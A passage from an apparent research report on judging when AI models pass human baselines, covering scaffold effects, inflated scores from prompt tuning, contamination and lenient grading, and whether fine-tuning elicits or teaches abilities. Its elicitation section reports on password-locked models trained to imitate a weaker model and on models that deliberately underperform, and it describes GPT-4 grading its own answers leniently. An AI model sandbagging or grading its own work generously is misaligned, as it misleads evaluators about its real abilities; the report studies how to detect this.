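Scaffolds also matter in programming when the model has too little context, so the difference is not due to programming itself. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) restricted a model to 20,480 tokens of context, a small fraction of what current models can handle. A scaffold that shortened old tool results and intervened when work stalled raised the number of tasks solved from 43 to 72 out of 169. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) compared five ways of managing a model's context and,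 according to Lencevicius's summary, found that the choice matters more as the context shrinks.

A better scaffold is thus most likely to move a model past a human baseline when the old one was losing something the model could not recover, or when the task allows the model to check its work but the old scaffold did not. A large gain is more suspect where a plain scaffold already provides a command line and enough memory. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a true difference of a dozen points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, it would detect a difference of 5 points about four times in five. Ten runs of one unchanged setup on SWE-bench Verified have differed by as much as 6 points, so a single run that puts a model 3 points above a human baseline is weak evidence that the scaffold caused the crossing.

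## Ruling out false crossings

A score can pass a human baseline by chance, even when the model has shown no new ability. This can also happen because the researcher tuned the prompt or scaffold to the test, the questions were in the model's training data, the model found the answers during the run, or the grader accepted wrong answers.

### Choosing the best of many prompts

Suppose a researcher tries 20 prompts on the same 200 questions, and the model's true accuracy is 60% with every one of them. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in one score, is

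√(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.035,

or about 3.5 points. If the 20 errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the largest will on average be 1.87 standard errors above zero. The best prompt would then score about 66.5%, which is 6.5 points too high. With a human baseline of 65%, the researcher would announce a crossing although no prompt was better than any other.

The real inflation is smaller because all the prompts are tested on the same questions. If the 200 questions happen to be easy for the model, all the scores rise together. Only the part of the error that differs between prompts can make one falsely appear better than the others. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the expected inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 would halve it to about 3.2 points.

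Tuning a prompt on the test can inflate the score by more than this. A researcher who reads the model's mistakes and rewrites the prompt to prevent them may end up giving hints for particular questions, and the formula doesn't limit how much those hints can raise the score. In both cases the gain shrinks on fresh questions, which is why Medprompt's result on questions its designers had not looked at was reassuring.

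An outdated score for the old method can also create a false gain. In *Sol loves to cheat*, the pseudonymous programmer jumploops (2026) describes building a scaffold for GPT-5.5 that solved 89.9% of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The model's published score in OpenAI's Codex was 83.8%. When jumploops reran Codex, it scored 88.8%, which reduced the new scaffold's lead to one task.

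### Questions the model has already seen

A sharp fall in scores on questions published after a model's training data ends is a clear sign that it memorised earlier ones. *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* describes a test on problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September 2021 and none from after 12 September. Given only a problem's title, it could link to the contest where the problem appeared.

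A subtler sign appears in *ARC-AGI-3*, which quotes the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on the older ARC puzzles. Models receive these puzzles as grids of numbers. Gemini called 3 green and 6 magenta, matching the puzzles' colour code, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor ARC. The model had evidently trained on a lot of similar material, though this doesn't prove that it had seen the private puzzles.

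Changing the prompt doesn't change what a model memorized in training, so contamination usually inflates the scores under both the old prompt and the new one. The gain from the new prompt may then be real and the crossing still false, because the people who set the human baseline hadn't seen the questions before. The gain is also doubtful if the new prompt resembles the text in which a question was published, since the resemblance could help the model recall the answer.

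### The perfect score on MIT coursework

In June 2023 a paper reported that GPT-4, with the right prompting, had correctly answered all 288 questions in a test drawn from MIT's undergraduate courses in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science. Zhang, Florin and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models*, used a sequence of methods. GPT-4 first answered each question without examples, then graded its own answer against the official solution. Any question without full marks went on to the next method:

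| Method added | Questions solved |
|---|---|
| Question only | 90% |
| Three similar questions with their solutions | 93% |
| Chain of thought | 95% |
| Criticising and revising its own answer | 97% |
| Answering in the role of named experts | 100% |

Three MIT students, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, published a critique within days. They had found at least ten questions that nobody could answer from the information given. One depended on an earlier problem missing from the dataset. 新智元 (2023) puts unanswerable and invalid questions at about 4% of the test in *GPT-4拿MIT满分遭质疑*, a Chinese report on the critique. A perfect score was therefore a sign of error, since an honest grader could not have given full marks.

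The students traced the score to two leaks. Many of the "similar questions" in the prompts matched the test question almost word for word, so the prompts gave GPT-4 the solution. The test also contained 14 duplicates or near-duplicates.

The second leak was the grading loop, which used the official solution to decide whether GPT-4 should try again. The code that 新智元 reprints allows up to 15 graded answers per question. About 16% of the questions were multiple choice, and random guessing among four options would find the right one within 15 tries almost 99% of the time. In effect, the paper reported a pass@k score with an oracle as if it were an ordinary exam mark.

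The code also had a bug that swapped the question and the expert's name in the first prompt, so it told GPT-4 "You are" followed by the question, then asked it to answer the expert's name. When the students reran the plain prompt and people graded the answers, about 58% of the first 96 were correct, compared with the paper's 90%. The human grading was preliminary, but the size of the gap suggests that GPT-4 had graded its own answers very leniently.

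Three of the co-authors, all MIT professors, then issued a statement, which Wccftech's *No, ChatGPT-4 can't get an MIT degree* (2023) quotes. It said that Iddo Drori, the senior author, had posted the paper without the consent of many co-authors and after hearing of problems with it. The statement ended, "And no, GPT-4 cannot get an MIT degree." But as the students acknowledged, they had shown only that the paper failed to prove its claim, not that GPT-4 lacked the ability. The authors later withdrew the paper.

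People can also grade badly. OpenAI announced that GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile on the US bar exam, which lawyers must pass to practise. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) found that the graders had compared GPT-4's essays with good answers from Maryland candidates instead of using the official guidelines. Against people who passed the exam, GPT-4 was at the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays, according to Fast Company Middle East. That drop reflects the tougher comparison group as well as the grading error.

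### The superhuman forecaster

In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, announced FiveThirtyNine, a forecasting bot that consisted of GPT-4o with a prompt and a news search. *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reported that the bot did better than experienced human forecasters and about as well as crowds of them. The test used 177 events from the forecasting site Metaculus, and the outcomes were already known.

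Backtesting, which means testing a model's forecasts on events that have already happened, works only if the model cannot learn the outcome. The model may have learned it in training, if training ended later than the researchers think. It can also find the outcome through search, because an article with an old date may have been edited since, and a search engine may rank pages higher because of what happened later. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) argues that such leaks make many claims of human-level forecasting hard to trust.

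A critic quoted in the online discussion *AI forecasting bots incoming* found that information about a question in the Metaculus dataset had leaked through GPT-4o's weights. The question concerned Mike Johnson becoming Speaker of the US House of Representatives at the end of October 2023, and the model could report that he had. The Center had assumed that GPT-4o had no information from after October 2023.

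The critic then ran the bot's code on 324 questions, all opened after November 2023. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The bot scored 0.195 and the Metaculus crowd 0.141, so the bot improved on 0.25 by only about half as much as the crowd did. This is strong evidence against parity with the crowd. It is weaker evidence about how the bot compares with one experienced forecaster, because a crowd usually beats most of its members.

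Competitors also objected quickly. In *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, nikos, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2024) called such claims misleading, but disclosed that they worked for an AI forecasting company whose product a simple prompted model would make obsolete.

Asking only about events that have not happened yet removes both leaks. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) introduced ForecastBench, which supplies new questions for this reason. But human forecasts can still leak in through the prompt. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that when GPT-4.5 was shown prediction-market prices, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in this result, but a model that copies the market price is borrowing human judgement.

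Sources disagree on whether AI has passed the best human forecasters. Metaculus compares bots with professional forecasters on live questions. According to its review *AI forecasting in 2026*, the bots trailed by 11.3 points on the site's scoring scale in the third quarter of 2024 and by 20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, and professionals still led every individual bot on its current leaderboard. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* argues that the crossing has happened, because people using specially adapted models report large profits on prediction markets and the stock market.

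Beating a market is a demanding test that rules out backtesting errors. But traders who lose money rarely talk about it, so reported profits are selected in the same way as the best of 20 prompts. The best private systems may well have passed the professionals, but the public head-to-head results still favour people.

### A scaffold that knows the games

A scaffold, like a prompt, can contain knowledge of a test. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize published a "harness" that scores 100% on all the public ARC-AGI-3 games by replaying moves that people had made. *ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes this overfitting to particular games from overfitting to the general type of game, such as when developers choose tools and write strategy advice that suit ARC-AGI-3 and little else. Testing on unseen games detects only overfitting to particular games.

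A scaffold from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of tr87 but left it at 0% on bp35. The scaffold lets a model write Python code to search its record of past moves. It solved the three games its builders had worked with in about as many actions as people needed.

The result on tr87 alone would suggest that Opus 4.6 had nearly reached the official human baseline. The jump does show that the model could read the frames and play well with help, so its original 0% was not evidence of inability.

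Differences between the games better explain the contrast between tr87 and bp35. Overfitting to particular games can't explain it, since the builders had seen neither game. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) later tested two newer models in several scaffolds. With the best scaffold, both models scored 100 on tr87 but less than 9 on bp35. The example therefore shows the risk of judging a scaffold by one or two games, and is weaker evidence about overfitting.

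### Better scaffolds or extra attempts

Some researchers now have a model improve its own scaffold by reading logs of failed runs, rewriting the code and trying again. Each round gives the system another attempt at the tasks, which could raise the score even if the rewriting were useless. Wang and colleagues separated the effect of rewriting from that of extra attempts by allowing every method five rounds on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved by three models. The last column counts a task as solved if any of the five attempts passed its tests, except in the first row, which had only one attempt.

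| Method | Without access to the tests | With access to the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original scaffold, one attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Revising the answer | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| Revising one scaffold for all tasks | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| Revising the scaffold for each task | 71.8 | 85.6 |

Compared with a single attempt, revising the shared scaffold seems to add more than 11 points when the tests are available, and independent attempts with the original scaffold add 14. In a final check, Wang and colleagues removed the overlap between practice and test tasks. They let the models improve the scaffold on 45 tasks, chose a version using 10 more, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% before and after the revision.

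On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, by contrast, letting Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite its scaffold as it played raised its score from 43.3 to 77.5 with the same limit on actions. GPT-5.6 Terra rose from 21.1 to 38.2. Extra attempts cannot explain these gains, since the comparison runs had them too. But the models adapted to each game separately, and the researchers kept the best score from each run, so the results don't show how the scaffolds would do on new games or how the models compare with people on a first attempt.

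*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) tested whether such revisions generalise. Models built 27 scaffolds from a minimal starting point, played five ARC-AGI-3 games with each, and revised each scaffold twice using the records of play. Another 20 games were held out and never influenced the revisions. The two sets of games began with similar scores, about 26 and 25. The revisions raised the average by 8.4 points on the practice games but by only 2.8 points (95% interval −1.4 to 7.4) on the held-out games, where 15 scaffolds improved and 12 got worse.

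The models were much better at building scaffolds than at deciding when to keep them. GPT-6 Astra's own scaffolds scored between 92.6 and 97.6, yet no model ever kept an existing version. When Lehmann and Vahdati instead picked the version that did best on the practice games, the average gain on the unseen games rose to 4.5 points, with an interval that excluded zero. They devised this rule after seeing the results, so it needs a new test. Single scores were also noisy, with a standard deviation of 4 points across ten runs of one unchanged scaffold.

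### Controls for a sound claim

A researcher who wants to show that elicitation caused a crossing should take these steps:

1. Fix the human baseline, the marking rules and the number of attempts before running the test.
2. Develop the prompt or scaffold on separate questions, remove any that duplicate test questions, and state how many versions were tried.
3. Rerun the old method on the same model, with the same budget of attempts and computing as the new one.
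4. Use questions written after the model's training ended or, for forecasts, events that have not yet happened.
5. Keep a log of searches and tool calls, block access to the answers, and read a sample of the successful runs.
6. Have people check a random sample of the grades without knowing which method produced each answer.
7. Repeat both methods several times, and claim a crossing only if the new score clears the baseline by more than the combined margin of error.

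If only one check of a published claim is possible, the score on held-out questions is the most useful, because it can show whether prompt selection, tuning or a tailored scaffold inflated the result. It will not reveal a lenient grader, and it will reveal memorisation only if the questions are also new to the model.

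## Deciding whether fine-tuning elicited an ability or taught it

Fine-tuning, unlike prompting, changes a model's weights, and enough of it can teach a model almost anything. When a fine-tuned model outperforms people on a test, the original model may already have had the ability or may have lacked it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that this distinction also matters for safety, because people with few resources may be able to bring out a dangerous ability that a model already has, while teaching it a new one takes more information.

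*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes exhibiting an ability from possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it does the task well, and possesses it if it would do the task well given some reasonable prompt that doesn't supply the ability. For translating French words, a prompt telling the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one containing a French dictionary is not. The definition is hard to apply when an ability appears after ten training examples but under no known prompt, because nobody can try every prompt. Researchers therefore look at how much the training had to add.

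### Four measures of what training added

Fine-tuning compute is the easiest measure to apply, but even 1% of the compute in a very large training run is enough to teach a model many new facts. The number of examples is a more relevant measure, although an example can be anything from a single letter to a long proof.

The number of trained parameters limits how much new information an update can store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that language models store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, 100 parameters would hold about 200 bits, or roughly 25 characters of uncompressed text. The limit is informative only when it is low, because ordinary fine-tuning can adjust billions of parameters and still add almost no new information. The most direct measure is the information a model gains from the training data, but this is also the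 hardest to calculate.

A low score on any of these measures does not prove that the model had the ability before fine-tuning, because some new abilities are simple to teach. A rule such as "add seven to every answer" takes only a few bits to teach, even if it never appeared in the model's earlier training data. The case for elicitation is strong when the ability is complex and the fine-tuning was light.

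### Excess description length

Donoway and colleagues measure information using the link between prediction and compression. If a model gives the correct answer a probability p, sending that answer to someone who has the same model takes −log₂ p bits. This is 2 bits if the model guesses evenly among four options, and about 0.1 bits if it gives the correct option a probability of 93%.

To calculate excess description length (EDL), a researcher records the cost of each training answer just before the model trains on it. After training ends, the researcher measures the average cost per answer on new test questions. Then

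EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L,

where ℓᵢ is the cost of training answer i, n is the number of training examples and L is the finished model's average cost per test answer. The sum is how badly the model predicted the answers as it went along, and n × L is how badly the finished model would predict the same number of new ones. The difference is the information the model absorbed that helps with new questions. Memorising doesn't count. If the training answers are random, the model gets no better at the test and its EDL is about zero.

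An invented example shows how this separates elicitation from teaching. Two models start by guessing on a four-option test, so each has a loss of 2 bits per answer. The first already has the subject knowledge but misinterprets the instructions, and five examples reduce its loss to 0.1 bits. The second lacks the subject knowledge, and its loss falls by 0.0019 bits with each example, so it needs 1,000 examples to reach 0.1.

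| Training examples | Elicited model: bits absorbed | Elicited model: cost per test answer | Taught model: bits absorbed | Taught model: cost per test answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.98 |
| 100 | 9.5 | 0.1 | 9.6 | 1.81 |
| 1,000 | 9.5 | 0.1 | 951 | 0.1 |

Both models start and finish with the same scores, but the taught model absorbs 100 times as much information during training. The total alone is not enough to tell them apart, because after 100 examples both have absorbed almost the same amount, though the elicited model has improved ten times as much. The trend also helps distinguish them, since the bits absorbed per example fall for the elicited model as the training set grows and rise for the taught one.

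Donoway and colleagues report the same two patterns in language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. In their most convincing experiment, they taught a model multiplication in advance, which changed a later task from taught to elicited and cut the information threshold by a factor of 10 to 100. *Bits That Count*, which uses the same measure, found that when a model already has an ability, a few bits from a single example can often unlock much of its best performance.

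EDL depends on the training procedure, so comparisons between models should use the same one. A model also absorbs bits when it learns how to format its answers, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. They developed the measure for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, and have not extended it to reinforcement learning.

### Training a handful of parameters

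Another approach is to limit how much fine-tuning can change the model and measure how much of the improvement remains. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning, and that training thousands to tens of thousands recovers 95%. Networks trained from scratch need a much less restricted update. In *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026), the number of adjustable values a small pretrained language model needed was about 0.5% of the number of parameters under study, compared with 14% to 32% for small networks trained from scratch. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough.

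Reinforcement learning can work with even smaller updates. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze all 7.6 billion weights of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained only 13 numbers. Each number sets how strongly to add a fixed random pattern built from the main directions in the model's own weights. They trained on grade-school mathematics problems, rewarding each correct answer, and accuracy rose from 76% to 91%. The 13 numbers occupy 26 bytes, which is far too little to store a knowledge of arithmetic.

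Supervised fine-tuning with the same 13 parameters reached only 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model trained to copy written solutions must also learn their irrelevant details, whereas a reward depends only on whether the answer is right. They think the model already had the necessary knowledge and mainly learned a style of answering, such as writing out longer solutions.

The rise from 76% may overstate the effect of training, because elsewhere the paper gives the untrained model a score of 88.2% on the same test. Six harder mathematics tests provide better evidence. Their average score rose from 40.3% to 50.1% when 13 parameters were trained and to 55.2% when all were, so training 13 parameters produced about two thirds of the full gain. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models for the same result, possibly because Qwen's pretraining included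 similar problems. If so, part of what the training elicited may have been memory of the test material.

This training was light only in the number of parameters it changed. The model made about 90,000 graded attempts, with four attempts at each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes. Whatever it gained from those attempts had to fit into 208 bits, so the parameter count is a better guide here than the number of examples, which might suggest that the training taught the ability.

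Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, restricted the update in a different way. They tried to reproduce the gains from reinforcement learning in the original models without changing any weights. Instead, they added a steering vector at each chosen layer that stays the same for every question and word. Such a vector can strengthen a tendency but can store little information about particular solutions. The vectors recovered more than 85% of the gain on most tasks.

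Steering vectors did much worse when Cai and colleagues used them to copy models that had not gone through reinforcement learning. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) found a similar divide in image generators, where the vectors matched the gains from reinforcement learning but fell short when supervised fine-tuning had taught a model to draw a subject it could not draw before. If a fixed vector reproduces a gain, that is good evidence of elicitation. If it fails, the training may have taught something new, or, as Cai and colleagues suggest, the correction may have had to vary from one input to the next.

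### Models with a known hidden ability

To test elicitation methods properly, researchers need a model that they know has the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by fine-tuning a strong model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden ability by further fine-tuning, without using the password.

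For programming and competition mathematics, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the lost performance. Recovering it on MMLU, the multiple-choice academic exam, took a few hundred. The models already had the ability in both cases, so the difference must come from the examples. A worked solution contains much more information than one letter out of four and, according to Greenblatt and colleagues, is harder to memorise. A fixed limit on the number of examples would therefore misclassify one kind of task or the other.

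Pythia-1B, the small model used to create the weak answers, serves as a rough control. The researchers had fine-tuned it to imitate the strong model, and it still performed poorly. The strong model recovered with very little training because it already had the ability.

Demonstrations from one category of mathematics problem also restored performance in the others, even when different subjects had separate passwords. Such transfer is a useful sign of elicitation in other cases, since a few worked geometry problems are unlikely to teach a model algebra. A lack of transfer doesn't show that fine-tuning taught the ability, because a model may need separate demonstrations to elicit each ability it already has.

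Fine-tuning sometimes failed to recover an ability that was certainly there. Demonstrations from a weaker model left performance below the locked model's true level, however many the researchers used. Reinforcement learning worked for programming but did badly on mathematics when the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, because it almost never produced a correct solution to reward. Results also vary by chance when there are very few demonstrations. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) tested models that deliberately underperform. Over five trials with four demonstrations each, scores from full fine-tuning had standard deviations of roughly 7 to 10 points on one model. A more restricted intervention gave steadier results, and with four demonstrations it beat full fine-tuning with sixteen.

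Password-locked models may be unusually easy to unlock, because the researchers had recently trained them to do the task well. In a toy experiment, small models trained with the lock from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues made unlocking harder with circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal representations unless the password is present. Prompting could still recover the ability on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task only fine-tuning could.

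Other experiments start with an ability that fine-tuning seems to have removed. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), researchers trained story-writing models to stop producing plot twists. The models' scores for twists dropped almost to zero, but further fine-tuning easily restored the ability. The models' internal activity still contained most of the information needed to recognise stories with twists, so the first fine-tuning had suppressed the ability without erasing it.

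Outside such experiments, one training run can elicit and teach at the same time. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned a Llama model on the identification codes of 800 medical terms. Before training, they prompted the model for each code 50 times and counted a fact as latent if at least one answer was right. The model learned latent facts after an average of 2.9 passes through the data, and the others after 11.4. After 20 passes, it had learned 98.4% of the latent facts and 69.7% of the rest. Most of the overall gain therefore came from teaching. The training hardly generalized to other codes, since in a parallel test on gene terms the model learned only 5.8% of the codes it had not trained on.

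More studies could check whether a model already has an ability by sampling it repeatedly before fine-tuning, since this takes little compute. The check works best when a lucky guess is very unlikely, as with a seven-digit code, and would be useless on a four-option test.

### A thousand worked solutions

In early 2025 two teams reported strong mathematical reasoning after fine-tuning a model on 1,000 or fewer examples. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) chose 1,000 difficult questions and paired each with a long chain of thought from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these for 26 minutes on 16 chips. Its score on the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 26.7% to 50%. The score reached 56.7% when they also made the model reason for longer by adding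 the word "Wait" whenever it began to stop. *LIMO* (Ye and colleagues, 2025) reported 57.1% on the same contest after fine-tuning the same starting model on 817 examples.

Both teams conclude that pretraining had already supplied the ability to reason. Muennighoff and colleagues say their fine-tuning "just activates it". Two of their results support this. Training on all 59,000 questions they had collected gave 53.3% on AIME, not reliably better than training on the chosen 1,000, so the benefit levelled off early. Only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions were correct, which suggests the model learned a way of working more than particular results.

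The main objection is that the solutions came from stronger models. Gemini scored 60% on AIME, and its long chains of thought show when to check a step, abandon an approach or try another. A thousand of them contain far more information than a thousand exam answers, and Qwen might have learned these techniques from them. The choice of examples also mattered more than it should have if any long solution could activate the ability. When the researchers chose 1,000 questions only for variety, the model scored 26.7% on AIME, no better than before training.

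A fairer test would train the model only on its own solutions. Reinforcement learning comes close, since the model makes its own attempts and learns only which ones succeeded. So Morris and colleagues' experiment with 13 parameters is better evidence that Qwen models already had much of the ability, though it used a smaller model and produced a lower AIME score, 16%. For *s1* and *LIMO*, elicitation more likely explains much of the gain, but neither study rules out that the model learned some of the ability from stronger models.

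### Fine-tuned models and literary prose

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, fine-tuning moved AI models past a human baseline. AI models and writers with graduate training in creative writing wrote short passages in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Readers compared the passages without knowing who or what had written them.

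The table gives odds ratios for the expert readers. A value above 1 means they favoured the AI, and a value below 1 means they favoured the human writer.

| AI system | Quality of writing | Match to the author's style |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted models | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| ChatGPT, fine-tuned on the author's works | 1.87 | 8.16 |

The experts strongly preferred people to the prompted models, but preferred the fine-tuned model to people. The crossing is much clearer for style than for quality. The prompted models came from three companies and only ChatGPT was fine-tuned, so the two rows are not an exact before-and-after comparison of one model.

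The measures of elicitation do not agree about this case:

- **Computing:** Fine-tuning and generating the text cost a median of $81 per author, which is trivial beside the original training. This favours elicitation.
- **Examples:** The researchers trained on an author's complete works, vastly more text than the single demonstration that often unlocked a password-locked model. This leaves plenty of room for teaching.
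- **Parameters:** OpenAI does not disclose how many parameters its fine-tuning service changes.
- **Information:** The study did not measure EDL. The books may also have been in ChatGPT's pretraining data, in which case the model would have had less to learn from them.

The two results probably have different explanations. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that fine-tuning removed the clichés and other habits that had counted against the prompted models. AI-detection software flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. A model that has read a lot of good prose can presumably write without those habits, so the gain in quality looks largely like elicitation. Matching a particular author may also have required new information. Fine-tuning the model on one author and asking it to imitate another would help test this. If quality still improved but the match to the second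 author's style did not, that would support the view that the two results have different explanations.

### The legal threshold for modified models

European law also uses computing to distinguish small modifications from large ones. The EU's AI Act gives the provider of a general-purpose AI model duties such as documenting how it was trained. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. If the modifier cannot find that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model that the law treats as a systemic risk.

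Fine-tuning that elicits abilities usually falls far below this line. The chips used for *s1* can each perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so seven chip-hours is at most 2.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a thousandth of the lowest fallback threshold. The rule is easy to apply and spares small developers from duties designed for large ones. But it measures the size of the modification, not its effect, so someone could elicit a dangerous ability for a few dollars without becoming the model's provider.

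## Choosing which event dates the crossing

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. In November 2023, Microsoft published the prompt that raised GPT-4's score on medical questions above the 87% threshold. The crossing could be dated to either month or to any of several events in between.

### Five candidate events

| Event | What its date measures | Evidence needed | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
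| End of training | When the weights first existed | The developer's training records | How fast training methods improve |
| First internal use | When the developer's staff could first use the model | Internal logs or a statement from the developer | Risks inside the company, including theft of the weights |
| Public release | When outsiders could first use the model | A dated announcement and an exact version name | Public access |
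| Discovery of the elicitation method | When someone first obtained the score | Dated code or experiment logs | How fast elicitation improves |
| Publication of the result | When other people could learn the method and repeat it | A dated paper that includes the prompt or scaffold | Economic effects |

A crossing happens on the day of the first run that beats the baseline. Researchers seldom publish that date, so the publication date usually stands in for it, which makes the crossing look later than it was.

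For misuse by the public, the model's release date is the cautious choice. An outsider needs both the model and the method, but someone planning harm might find the method before it is published and tell nobody. For economic effects, the method's publication is only the earliest likely date, because companies still have to hear of the method, pay for it and build it into their work.

The events don't always happen in the order the table lists them. Chain-of-thought prompting was well known before GPT-4 came out, so a crossing that needed only that prompt could happen as soon as anyone had the model.

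### The dates for GPT-4

The early dates come from OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, which describes how the company tested the model for risks, and the later ones come from Microsoft's two medical papers. The last column is measured from December 2022, when Google published Flan-PaLM's score, the first clearly above the 60% mark.

| Event | Date | Months after Flan-PaLM's result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI finishes training GPT-4 | August 2022 | −4 |
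| OpenAI starts evaluating it and recruiting outside experts | August 2022 | −4 |
| OpenAI tests the launch version | 10 March 2023 | 3 |
| OpenAI releases GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3 |
| Microsoft develops Medprompt | Between March and November 2023 | 3 to 11 |
| Microsoft publishes Medprompt | November 2023 | 11 |

The date of Medprompt's development is an inference. In March, Nori and colleagues left better prompts to future work.

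If we date both crossings by publication, AI took 11 months to get from the pass mark to the 87% line. The interval falls to zero if we date them by public release. Flan-PaLM was not available to the public, as Nori and colleagues noted in March 2023, so GPT-4 was the first public model clearly past 60%, and it later passed 87% as well.

The −4 in the table comes from comparing a training date for GPT-4 with a publication date for Flan-PaLM. Taken literally, it would mean that AI reached the expert line before it could pass the exam. An interval should run between two events of the same kind.

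August 2022 is also an imprecise date for the end of training, because it probably marks the end of pretraining and OpenAI kept improving the model afterward. The company distinguishes the base model from an early version fine-tuned to follow instructions and a launch version fine-tuned further to be helpful and harmless. These versions can score differently. On MedQA, the base model scored almost five points higher than the released one. Training of the released weights ended sometime between August 2022 and March 2023.

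### Models that outsiders cannot test

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had earned 35 of 42 points on the problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Engadget's *OpenAI's experimental model achieved gold at the International Math Olympiad* reported that the model had solved five of the six problems. OpenAI also said, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, that it did not plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the researcher Alexander Wei said the final push took perhaps a couple of months.

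OpenAI published this model's result before releasing the model, so a record limited to public models would date the crossing too late. The public did not have to wait for OpenAI's release, however, because Huang and Yang reached the same 35 points that year by adding a checking loop to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already public.

Outsiders can rarely verify what a company had internally and when. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, got extensive access to Anthropic in 2026 to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers cannot check them against that evidence.

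### Changed and retired models

One product name can cover several sets of weights. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability. Their list includes two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one from June 2024 with a score of 1.81 and one from October 2024 with 1.97. Leading models gained about 0.55 a year on this scale, so the difference equals about three and a half months of progress.

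A version date in the model's name prevents this confusion, but a company can also change a hosted model without changing its name. Such a change might explain why GPT-4's simple-prompt scores rose about 2.5 points between Microsoft's March and November studies. If so, new weights produced part of the apparent gain from Medprompt, and neither August 2022 nor March 2023 is the right starting date for those weights.

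Companies also retire models, which tends to make crossings look later than they were, because no one can try new methods on a retired model. A prompt invented this year might have taken a retired model past a human baseline, but researchers will credit the crossing to a later model that they can still run. METR's main measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January, it re-estimated the time horizons of only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer available.

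### Baselines measured after the AI result

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR timed skilled people on software and research tasks and compared their performance with that of models going back to 2019. Nobody could have announced a crossing on those tasks in 2019, because the human times had not yet been measured.

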